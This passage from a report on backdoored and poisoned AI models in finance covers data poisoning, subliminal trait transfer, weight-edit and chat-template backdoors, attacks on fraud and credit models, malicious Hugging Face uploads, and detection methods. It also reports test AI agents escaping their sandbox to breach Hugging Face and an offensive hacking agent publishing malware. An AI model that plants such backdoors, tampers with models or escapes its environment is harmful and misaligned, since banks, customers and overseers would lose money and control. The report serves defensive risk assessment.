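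At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get poisoned text into 250 documents of the final dataset. Automated posting could reach that number, but the researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages rather than posting on live sites, so they did not measure how often a moderator or a login requirement would have stopped them. Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents in the 250-document study, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would create a backdoor.

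Developers' own processing can also remove the poison. To improve their data, some developers use a language model to rewrite documents. When Graf and colleagues did this, the rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 250-document study but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about companies. They also found that advertisements were a poor way to plant text, because the part of a page that crawlers save usually doesn't include the text of advertisements.

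### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Poisoned data can look harmless to a person reading it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student still began to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, and the researchers saw similar effects when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

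The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Consistent with this, the researchers proved mathematically that if the two models start from the same weights, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers carry a faint trace of how the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point, and a model that started from different weights cannot pick it up.

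A financial vendor could unknowingly meet this condition by fine-tuning a popular open-weight model on synthetic data that another company produced with an altered copy of the same model. A review of the data for offensive or misleading text would find nothing. But the main experiments tested general traits, which the student shows all the time. They did not show that a backdoor would pass to the student through data that never includes its trigger.

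### Changing a finished model

The simplest way for an attacker who has a model's weights to corrupt it is to train it further and release the altered copy. The attacker controls all of the new training data, so they don't need to get poisoned documents into someone else's dataset or past a filter.

Careless fine-tuning can noticeably reduce a model's general performance. Souly and colleagues tested a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them without it. But its accuracy on a set of easy science questions had fallen from 95% to 75%. A version fine-tuned without poison scored even lower, at 50%, so the narrow training data probably caused the drop, not the backdoor. A buyer who knew the original model's score might still notice such a drop. A more careful attacker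 would mix in general training data to avoid it.

Weight editing avoids most of this training. Some researchers interpret parts of a language model's layers as a memory that associates an input pattern with an output. In a simplified version, a layer multiplies a pattern *k* by a weight matrix *W* to produce the output *Wk*. Suppose the trigger produces the pattern *t* and the attacker wants the output *v*. Replacing *W* with *W* + (*v* − *Wt*)*t*ᵀ/(*t*ᵀ*t*) makes the layer output exactly *v* for the trigger and doesn't change its output for any pattern at right angles to *t*. Patterns in real models overlap, so an edit also changes other outputs slightly, and editing methods try to limit this.

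Researchers have built backdoors in this way since at least 2021. Early attacks changed how a model represents a single trigger word, while two later methods, BadEdit and MEGen, edited small groups of weights in the model's memory-like layers, according to *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). *BadEngram*, by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, describes an attack that confines its changes to a component found only in some recent models.

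This component is a large table of learned values. As the model reads a text, it looks up short sequences of tokens in the table and adds what it finds to its internal state. If *h* is the state at some point in the text and *e* is the retrieved value, the new state is roughly *h* + *αVe*, where the matrix *V* converts *e* into a form the rest of the model can use and the gate *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to add. DeepSeek proposed one such design, Engram, and the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains another.

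This kind of table suits a backdoor because the same trigger always leads to the same entries. Fogel and colleagues trained the memory component on pairs of inputs that differed only in the trigger. They rewarded the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present and the clean model's answer when it was absent, and kept all other weights fixed.

The researchers first tested the attack on a very small model, with 14.2 million weights, that sorted inputs into five classes. It gave the attacker's answer on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of inputs without it, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. Closing the gates over the trigger cut the attack success rate to 0.32%. When they copied the altered component's outputs into a clean model, that model's rate was also 96.6%. Together, these tests show that the backdoor in this small model worked through the memory component.

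The test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was more realistic. The researchers changed 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion weights, or 0.019%. They altered only the weights that control how the table's contents enter the calculation and left the table itself unchanged. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. On 115 requests from a standard safety test, the backdoored model complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. The clean model complied 3.5% of the time with the trigger. On 50 requests from a second test, a separately trained version complied 64.0% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

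Every request was wrapped in text designed to get around the model's refusals, so the trigger was not solely responsible for the model's compliance. The backdoor also failed on about half the requests in the first test, which makes it less reliable than the figures for the small model suggest. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model answered 84 correctly and the original 87, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. When the researchers added an Engram component to an older DeepSeek model that had none, the trigger raised compliance to 79.5%, but the model already complied 23.9% of the time without the trigger, which would make such a backdoor much easier to notice.

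Fogel and colleagues conclude that a buyer cannot rely on checking a model's main weights. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, though, an ordinary hash of all the files would reveal the change, because the developer ships the memory component in the same files as the rest of the model. The warning applies more to models whose memory component is a separate download. The researchers do not claim that anyone has used the attack, and they tested only the few existing models of this type.

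### Conversion, compression and adapters

Many firms don't run a model exactly as its developer released it. A third party may have converted it to another file format, compressed it to run on cheaper hardware or added an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Each change gives someone else an opportunity to tamper with the model and makes the result harder to compare with the original.

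Conversion can add a backdoor outside the weights. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, put one into the list of operations a computer follows to run the model. The added operations checked for a trigger phrase and switched off the model's tendency to refuse when they found it. In tests with Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, the attack worked on more than 60% of harmful requests and hardly changed the weights. A bank that compared only the weights of a converted model with the originals could miss it.

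A converted file may also include a chat template, a short program that arranges the user's message and the system's instructions into the form the model expects. An altered template can add hidden instructions to a conversation without changing any of the model's weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes tests of this attack on 18 open models from seven families. The paper concerns GGUF, a file format people often use to share models that run on their own machines.

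Compression usually means rounding the weights to fewer digits. This changes nearly every number in the file, so its hash will not match the developer's even if the third party is honest. To check the file, a buyer would have to repeat the compression with the same software and settings and compare the results. Rounding can also turn a harmless model into a harmful one if an attacker has prepared the weights for it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models that behaved normally at full precision and badly after standard compression. A bank that tested only the original file would therefore learn little about the compressed file it runs.

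An adapter adds its own weights to the calculation when the model runs but leaves the base model's files unchanged, so their hash still matches. Fogel and colleagues note that researchers have hidden backdoors in adapters too. A bank therefore has to check and test the base model and adapter together, and test them again if the vendor replaces the adapter.

### What the experiments assume about access

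All of these experiments assume that the attacker has some kind of access. Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a fixed number of training examples. Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned documents reach the training data at random positions, and Fogel and colleagues assume that the user loads the altered model. Anthropic argues that access, more than the number of documents, was already the main difficulty for attackers, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would enter the training data could make that page longer.

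The chance that a bank's model contains a working backdoor depends on both how often attackers gain access and how often the attack then succeeds. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time once someone can write to a vendor's training data. If attackers gain that access at one vendor in 1,000, about 0.09% of vendors will have a backdoored model. If they gain it at one in 20, the figure is 4.5%. The risk to banks is 50 times greater in the second case, even though the attack's success rate in the laboratory is the same.

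Graf and colleagues' estimate for comment sections is a rare attempt to measure access to training data, and it covers public web text. It does not measure access to a vendor's private payment records, which depends on staff permissions, the security of clients' data feeds and whether anyone reviews new records before training. Estimating that risk would require evidence from vendors, such as who can change their training data and how often someone has tried to do so without permission.

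## Experiments on fraud, credit and transaction models

The models that banks use to score payments and borrowers are usually much smaller than language models, and their inputs are tables of numbers or lists of transactions instead of prose. These inputs often have no free text where an attacker could hide a strange phrase as a trigger, so the trigger has to be something a customer can do or enter on a form, such as a particular series of purchases.

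### A trigger made of purchases

Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in models that process a bank customer's card history. Each history was a chronological list of merchant category codes, which show what kind of business received each payment. The researchers used three public datasets and four types of neural network: an LSTM (which processes one purchase at a time), an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer.

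| Dataset | What the model predicts | Customer histories | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Whether the customer will soon leave | 3,890 | 55–64% |
| Age | Which of two age groups the customer is in | 29,862 | 58–64% |
| Status | Whether the customer is married | 721,580 | 62–63% |

None of these tasks is fraud detection. The clean models also performed poorly. The two answers were about equally common in each dataset, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

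In the basic attack, the researchers chose two rare merchant codes, added one of them to the end of 10% of the training histories and reversed those customers' labels. In another version, the trigger was a sequence of two codes. To use such a backdoor, a customer would buy something from the right kinds of merchant shortly before the bank ran the model.

On the Churn data, one or two rare codes were enough to trigger the backdoor. Common codes, each making up at least 1% of purchases, would look less odd, but the attacker needed four or five of them. In one test, the LSTM responded to the trigger only when it came at the end of the purchase history, so a single later purchase might have stopped the backdoor from working.

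The researchers assumed that the bank already had a clean model and would compare its answers with the new model's on held-out data. They measured how often the two models gave the same label and how closely their rankings of customers matched, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. With ordinary poisoning and a two-code trigger, the models agreed on only 62% of customers in the small Churn dataset, with a correlation of 0.32. A bank that ran the comparison would surely have noticed the difference.

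Altering the weights directly concealed the backdoor best. The researchers started from the clean model and changed only the 128 numbers that represented each of the two rare codes. The model uses those numbers only when a customer's history contains one of the codes, so every other customer gets exactly the same score as before. Accuracy on clean test data was unchanged to three decimal places for all 12 combinations of dataset and network.

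This concealment weakened the attack. With the trigger present, the models gave the attacker's label to 82–86% of customers in the Status data but only 41–67% in the Churn data. A model that ignored the trigger would still match the reversed labels in 36–45% of the Churn cases, because it was wrong that often. The backdoor in the LSTM with attention had almost no effect on that dataset.

A third design added a detector that switched to a separate, malicious output layer when it found the trigger. That layer gave the attacker's label to 95% or more of triggered histories in all three datasets. But the model gave the same output as the clean one for only 71–89% of ordinary customers, and anyone who could read its files would see the extra parts.

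### Card payments and customer tables

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested attacks on models that read tables, including public datasets of card payments and bank marketing. The models were three neural networks and XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting.

The method first turns each category, such as a type of job, into a number based on how often it occurs. It then searches for a single set of changes, *δ*, that makes a model more likely to give the attacker's chosen answer for many records. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that a model gives this answer for record *x*, the search minimises the average of −ln *f*(*x* + *δ*), plus a penalty for moving far from the most common values. The attacker applies *δ* to 1% to 10% of the training records, relabels them and turns the numbers back into categories.

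XGBoost's decision trees don't provide the gradients that this search needs, so the researchers found *δ* using a neural network and reused it on XGBoost. With 1% of the bank-marketing records poisoned, XGBoost gave the attacker's answer for 94–95% of triggered records. Its accuracy on clean records was just under 85%, compared with 85.3% for a clean model.

The card fraud results do not show how many real frauds a poisoned model would let through. With 1% poisoning, XGBoost labelled 99.87% of triggered payments legitimate. That calculation almost certainly included payments that were already legitimate, because the dataset contains only about 500 frauds, too few to produce a figure as precise as 99.87%. About 99.8% of all payments in the dataset are legitimate, so a clean model would score almost as high.

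The reverse attack shows more clearly that the trigger controlled the model. When the researchers trained the model to label triggered payments as fraud, it did so 99.93% of the time. This attack would be more useful for blocking someone's payments than for stealing money. Most of the columns are anonymised combinations of the original payment details, so a criminal could not easily make a real payment with the required values.

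Tajalli and colleagues also trained models on poisoned data with Google's commercial AutoML service. The trigger worked about 97% of the time or more on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning. Isolation Forest, a common method for finding unusual records, identified none of the 520 poisoned records in a census dataset.

A vendor can't assume that regularly retraining its fraud model will remove a backdoor. To imitate changing customer behaviour, the researchers shifted the values of some columns in a quarter of the training records and trained the models again. The attack's success rate on one network, TabNet, fell to 19% with the census data and 24% with a dataset about forests, but on another, SAINT, it remained at 99% and 92%.

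A bank's live system usually surrounds a model with fixed rules, payment limits and human review. Neither team tested a live system, so their success rates measure only control over the model's answer. A thief would also have to get past the other checks.

### Models trained jointly by several institutions

Federated learning lets banks train a joint model while keeping their own records and exchanging only the results of their calculations. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, ranks backdoors in these joint models among the most serious risks.

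Several banks that hold similar records about different customers can train a fraud model together. Each bank trains a copy of the model and sends its weight changes to a central server, which combines them. According to *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025), a dishonest member could use its updates to make the joint model ignore payments involving a particular account number. Some schemes let the server see only the combined update, which protects customers' privacy but also prevents the server from finding out which member sent a strange update.

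The experimental evidence for this arrangement is less direct than the survey's rankings suggest. One of the backdoors the survey discusses had a 91.68% success rate, but it was tested on photographs. It is not known whether the same method would work on payment records.

In the other arrangement, called vertical federated learning, institutions hold different information about the same customers. *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack on two public credit datasets, LendingClub and Zhongyuan. In the paper's scenario, a bank and a lending platform each process their own data about an applicant and send the resulting numbers to a credit agency, which combines them to decide whether to approve the loan. The lending platform is the attacker and wants the agency to approve weak applicants.

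The platform cannot change any labels, because only the agency knows who defaulted. But during training, the agency returns gradients, which each member uses to adjust its part of the model. Zeng and colleagues explain that the size of these gradients can reveal which borrowers belong to the rarer class. For the usual loss function, the size depends on |*q* − *y*|, where *q* is the predicted probability of default and *y* is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. If the model predicts a 5% probability of default for two borrowers, |*q* − *y*| is 0.95 for the one who defaulted, 19 times the 0.05 for the one who repaid.

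The platform uses this clue to guess some of the labels. As training continues, it alternates between improving its trigger and adding the trigger to its own data. Later, it can add the trigger to the data of any applicant it wants approved, and the applicant doesn't have to do anything. Chen and colleagues report success rates above 90%, and sometimes 100%, with no loss of performance on ordinary applicants.

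In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) dispute how well such results carry over to practice. They argue that a member that only supplies data may not know what the model predicts or how many possible answers it has, and that none of the existing attacks they examined would work without this knowledge. They also found that attacks with near-perfect published results could become practically useless on realistic datasets.

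Their classification does not include the attack by Chen and colleagues, which needs no labelled examples but assumes the platform knows that the model has two possible answers, one much rarer than the other. A lender in a credit-scoring scheme would probably know this, but a maker of fitness trackers that supplies data to an insurer, the example Zhao and colleagues use, might not. If the agency suspected a member, it could not simply exclude that member, because the model needs every member's numbers for each prediction. The agency would probably have to rebuild the whole system.

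### The Jev decision model

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers questions about a text by choosing from a fixed set of answers and giving probabilities. A bank could ask it whether to send a payment for fraud review. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical backdoor that changes the answer from "yes" to "no" when a suspicious payment's description starts with the word "cf". Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not test this backdoor, and their example of a bank approving a $25,000 transfer is also hypothetical.

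Their backdoor experiment used NanoJev, a separate small model that they could train themselves, to send customer-support requests to the right team. With poisoned examples equal to 5% of the clean training set, the trigger made the model send 76–98% of requests to the billing team, depending on the trigger and training method. At 10%, the range was 93–100%.

The poisoned models were also more accurate on clean requests (90–94%) than the original model (84%), so a buyer comparing them on a standard test would have picked a backdoored one. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to the additional training on the tasks, not to the backdoor.

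### Why a validation sample misses the trigger

Suppose a fraud model scores each payment together with the customer's last three purchases, and an attacker's trigger is a particular sequence of three merchant codes, each accounting for 0.1% of purchases. If purchases were independent, the chance of this sequence coming before a given payment would be *p* = 0.001³, or one in a billion. Real purchases are related, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

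If each test payment has probability *p* of containing the trigger, the probability that at least one of *N* payments contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is about one in a billion, a million test payments give a probability of about 0.1%. The bank would need to test about three billion payments for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

The invented results below assume a test set of 2,000 fraudulent and 998,000 legitimate payments, and a backdoor that changes only the model's output for triggered payments.

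| Result | Clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger in test | Backdoored model, one triggered fraud in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,799 |
| False alarms | 4,990 | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Share of frauds caught | 90.00% | 90.00% | 89.95% |
| False alarm rate | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.48% | 99.48% | 99.48% |

The middle column applies to about 99.9% of such tests. Ermilova and colleagues came close to this ideal case by editing only the numbers for two merchant codes. A model trained on poisoned data would differ slightly more from a clean one, but ordinary retraining also changes these figures slightly.

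A test set can contain many triggered payments without exposing the backdoor. If a vendor sets aside part of its poisoned data for testing, the triggered payments in that part carry the attacker's labels. The model predicts those same labels, so its wrong answers count as correct. A bank can avoid this by testing on payments whose outcomes it has confirmed itself, but the test can expose the backdoor only if some of those payments contain the trigger.

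Cruder poisoning is easier to find. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment on insurance claims in which reversing 5% of the training labels reduced the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. They also describe an attack that added a few bad examples at each retraining. In a test on artificial data, the error rate was 0.73% after ten rounds but reached 30% after fifteen. A bank facing such an attack would do better to compare each update with a fixed early version as well as the previous one.

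### What later losses can reveal

After deploying a card-fraud model, a bank monitors outcomes mainly by counting payments that the model approved and customers later reported as fraud. Suppose the bank in the example handles a million payments a day and normally misses 200 frauds. If frauds are independent, the daily number of misses has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 200. A bank that investigates when the number is three standard deviations above normal would need about 42 extra missed frauds in a day to start an investigation.

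A criminal who used the trigger for ten $500 payments a day would stay well below that. Over 30 days, the bank would expect 6,000 missed frauds, with a standard deviation of about 77. The criminal's 300 extra frauds would probably stand out, but $150,000 would already have been stolen. Each week that customers took to report the payments would add $35,000. Real fraud also rises and falls with holidays and new scams, so the bank might need a higher threshold and lose more before it noticed.

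Looking for features that the missed frauds share could be much faster. If ten of them each came after the same three unusual purchases, coincidence would be very unlikely. The loss by then would be $5,000 plus whatever the criminal took while the reports came in. Investigators could start with confirmed frauds that the model had scored as especially safe. They would need the model's inputs, including the earlier purchases, as well as its scores.

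Monitoring can't prevent the first loss, and a criminal might use the trigger only once, for a very large payment. A payment limit that doesn't depend on the model's score would cap that loss.

Credit models take longer to check because borrowers can keep paying for months before they default. A group that obtained 50 loans of $20,000 each would have $1 million before the bank saw the first missed payment. Money laundering may not cause any customer to lose money and complain, so the bank might never find out that its model approved the wrong payments.

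## Incidents recorded in model repositories and at suppliers

Outside the laboratory, security researchers have repeatedly found models altered to harm users. Most of the attackers put malicious code in the model's files or hid instructions in the text the model receives. Backdoors in the weights are harder to find, and even the largest recent search did not cover them.

### A scan of Hugging Face

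On 26 November 2026, the security research group malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five repositories held malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Two accounts had published the five models, all in the GGUF format.

The first account, Mir2k, hid a Windows program after the end of the weights in two model files. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of a file listed in its header, so the extra data did not affect the models. At first, nothing could start the program. On 26 November the attacker rewrote the models' chat templates so that each answer began with a command. If a user ran the command in Windows PowerShell, it would unpack and start the hidden program, which could steal saved passwords, record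 keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical models with no hidden program. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template secretly added an order to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had let the model run commands on their computer. It fits the definition of a backdoor because the behaviour was hidden and needed a trigger. But it was in the template, which anyone can open and read, rather than in the weights.

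The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates what the scan measured, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that anyone who downloaded the two Mir2k models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that revealed the command. Those models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads.

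Accounts differ on how long the program went unused. ThreatRoundup dates the Mir2k repositories to 22 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the two models to 14 and 16 November. All five models had been downloaded a total of 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face removed them on 29 November, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, but this is not the rate of backdoored models, because the scan examined the structure of files and the text of 572,184 chat templates without running any model. A model whose weights made it approve payments after a trigger would have passed if its file and template looked normal. Malspark's tool for repairing infected files leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not remove such a backdoor.

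Even as a measure of poisoned templates, the rate depends on the denominator. Only a model with a template can have a poisoned one, and five in 572,184 is about 8.7 per million. The scan is also a snapshot of one day, so it missed anything Hugging Face had already removed.

In July 2025, Pillar Security showed that instructions could be hidden in chat templates. About 16 months later, Düzgün reported that attackers were using the method against real users.

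### Malicious code in look-alike models

In early 2024, the security company JFrog found roughly 100 uploads to Hugging Face that performed hidden and unwanted actions when a user loaded them. JFrog considered only ten "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

A year later, researchers at ReversingLabs found two more malicious models, which gave an outsider control of the user's computer over a network connection. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains how they got past Hugging Face's scanner. The models were pickle files that the attacker had deliberately broken partway through. A computer loading a pickle file runs its commands in order, so the malicious ones ran before the computer reached the break. The scanner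 reported an error at the break but did not flag the dangerous commands before it. Judging by screenshots of the repositories, the models had been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

Attackers have since relied more on look-alikes of well-known models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake version of the open-weight model Qwen2, uploaded in March 2026, that contained no real weights, only a small file that gave the attacker remote access. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a description nearly identical to the original's. The copy's loading program installed software that stole information from Windows computers.

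A larger campaign began in September 2026. Pluto Security, another security company, found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency. Some models come with their own Python code, which users can allow to run. In these repositories, that code installed a mining program before any weights loaded. Hugging Face's scanners checked for known malware and unsafe file formats, so they missed harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code.

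In November, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the account behind a fake Llama model belonged to ARTEX, an AI agent designed for offensive hacking. The model stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's credentials. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, which had no weights. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

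| Case | Malicious repositories | Reported downloads | Response of Hugging Face's automated scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pickle files, February 2025 | 2 | Not reported | Missed both |
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | 1 | 108 in three days | No alert, though some scans had not finished |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | 1, plus 6 with similar code | About 244,000 for the main one | Not reported |
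| Qwen2 look-alikes, September–October 2026 | 31 | More than 32,000 | Missed the most popular one |
| AI agent's account, November 2026 | 13, including 2 fake models | Not reported; no known victim | No warning for the second fake model |
| GGUF models, November 2026 | 5 | 2,807 | No alert |

These cases do not show how often the scanners fail, because researchers have more reason to publish cases the scanners missed than cases they caught. Download counts are also a poor guide to harm. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated the fake Privacy Filter's download count to make the model look trustworthy. The model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours, so a bank that treated popularity as evidence of safety would have been misled.

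The number of repositories is just as hard to interpret, because nine of the 13 in the AI agent's account were tests and two others were meant to receive stolen data but were empty.

Several of these fakes contained no working model, so a firm would have noticed as soon as it tried to use one, but the malicious code could already have run by then. If a fraud-detection vendor loaded a fake base model on its training server, the attacker might reach the payment records of the vendor's client banks, even if the vendor deleted the fake a minute later and its finished fraud model was sound.

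### Names that change owners

A firm can also download the wrong model even when it uses the correct address. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its owner's name and the model's name. In 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that when an owner deleted their account, someone else could register the abandoned name and upload a different model under the old address. Any program that still used that address would then download the replacement.

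An attacker can also register an organisation's name on a model repository before the organisation does. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a researcher who had used malicious models in security tests, describes doing this on Hugging Face to mislead the organisation's engineers. The researcher thought such attacks were feasible mainly because of how Hugging Face handled organisations.

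A bank can reduce this risk by requesting a specific version of a model instead of whatever is currently at the model's address. That would also have kept out the malicious templates Mir2k added later, but not the program already hidden in the files.

### The breach of Hugging Face

An intruder who broke into Hugging Face could alter models without using a look-alike. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in by using a malicious dataset to make one of the company's servers run their code. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

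Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its published software packages were clean. It published a fuller timeline on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the timeline as showing that the agents had gained permission to make changes, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change or package among those it had released to users. OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that the agents had modified one private source repository, but that nobody had merged or released the change.

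The public evidence suggests that the breach did not alter any hosted model, but it does not prove this, because the companies could check only the records and files they had. Hugging Face's statement about tampering covers only public models, and a bank might keep its own fine-tuned model in a private repository.

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examines files that the agents left in two public repositories. HiddenLayer could not explain one finding, that the agents had changed a container image (a package of software ready to run on a server). The files covered less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign.

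OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, so they would have had little reason to corrupt a model, though a human attacker with the same access might have. A bank that recorded the hashes of its downloaded models before July can check whether the files on the site still match. A valid signature from the developer would allow a similar check without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

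### Behaviour without a known cause

Odd behaviour in a model's answers is much harder to explain than malicious code in a file, where investigators can usually show what the code was meant to do. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when the request mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though the subject was irrelevant to the programming task.

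This looks like a backdoor, since certain words in the input make the output worse. It also resembles the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. But in that experiment the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models themselves. With DeepSeek, at least three explanations are possible:

- Someone deliberately trained the model to write worse code for certain users.
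- DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and this affected its programming as a side effect.
- The model picked up an association between these subjects and poor or hostile answers from its training text, without anyone intending it.

A saboteur would probably want a particular flaw that they knew how to exploit, while a side effect of training would more likely cause assorted mistakes and spread to related subjects. The best evidence would come from comparing copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the problem first appeared during training on political content, a side effect would be more plausible, although a saboteur could have acted at the same stage. An outsider who has only the finished weights cannot make that comparison.

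A bank that uses such a model to write software can check the code for flaws without knowing the cause. The cause matters more when the bank decides whether to keep the model, because if someone had planted this behaviour, the bank would have good reason to suspect other triggers that nobody has tested.

Poisoning that makes a model visibly worse is easier to recognise. The best-known example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which kept learning from its users after release. Microsoft withdrew it within a day in 2016, after users had taught it to post abusive messages that everybody could read. If a bank's fraud model learns from poisoned payments, the public does not see its mistakes, and the bank may attribute them to a change in customers' habits.

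### Losses at financial firms

No published account of these incidents describes a bank, insurer or asset manager losing money because of a poisoned or tampered model. The accounts do not rule out such losses, because download counts do not identify users, some of whom may have worked for financial firms or their vendors.

The closest case involved Vietnamese financial organisations, but no corrupted model. Cyber Security News reports that the attackers stored malware in a Hugging Face dataset repository and used a malicious shortcut file to download it. Other criminals used the site similarly in late November 2026, when they created at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led people to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

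The AI agent designed its fake models to send stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, so the traffic might have looked routine at a bank or any other firm that uses the site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download models from Hugging Face but not upload anything to it.

### Rare attacks or undetected ones

Even if nobody has ever confirmed a loss at a financial firm from a backdoored model, many could have occurred if each was unlikely to be discovered and published. If each of *n* independent cases has a chance *d* of being discovered and published, the probability of hearing about none is (1 − *d*)^*n*. When *d* is 50%, that probability falls to about 3% after five cases, but when *d* is 1%, it takes about 300 cases to fall to 5%.

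Malicious code seems fairly likely to be discovered because it has to do something on a computer, such as open a connection or use the processor. During the Qwen2 campaign, researchers saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later. Antipov suggests that an administrator may have intervened. By contrast, a backdoor in a fraud model does nothing until the trigger arrives, and then it produces one wrong score among many.

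Some of the discoveries also depended on attackers' mistakes, so more careful attackers may have gone unnoticed. Pluto Security found the first wave of Qwen2 look-alikes because the attacker left backup files in a test account, and JFrog learned who was behind the fake Llama model because the agent published its own keys.

Even so, backdoors in weights are probably rare. Anyone who uploads a model can retrain it first, but the attackers in these cases used malicious code or altered templates instead, and some included no model at all. Malicious code can profit an attacker on almost any computer that runs it. Pluto Security estimates that the main cryptocurrency wallet in the Qwen2 campaign received about $5,000, and the attacker did not need to know what the victims used their servers for. To profit from a backdoored fraud-detection model, a criminal has to know which bank uses it and send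 that bank payments containing the trigger.

This argument is strongest for criminals who upload files to a public site and wait for strangers to download them. It is much weaker for an insider at a fraud-detection vendor, who knows which banks are clients and which payments the model scores. Scans like malspark's would not cover the vendor's models, because they are not in a public repository.

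## Trials of methods for detecting a backdoor

Ordinary validation samples rarely contain the trigger, so researchers have looked for traces of backdoors in the training data, in the weights and in how a model's outputs change when its inputs are altered. A bank's choice of method depends first on what it can access, because several methods need material that suppliers seldom provide.

| Method | What the tester needs | Forms of purchase where a bank could use it |
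|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | The training examples and a model trained on them | None as normally sold; possible for data the bank uses in its own fine-tuning |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, and usually some ordinary inputs | Downloaded open-weight model; vendor's product only if the vendor supplies the model file |
| Classifier trained on clean and corrupted models | The weights, and many reference models of the same kind | Downloaded open-weight model of a common type |
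| Probes of internal activations | The weights, and control of the computer that runs the model | Downloaded open-weight model on the bank's own systems |
| Behavioural testing | Inputs and outputs | All three |
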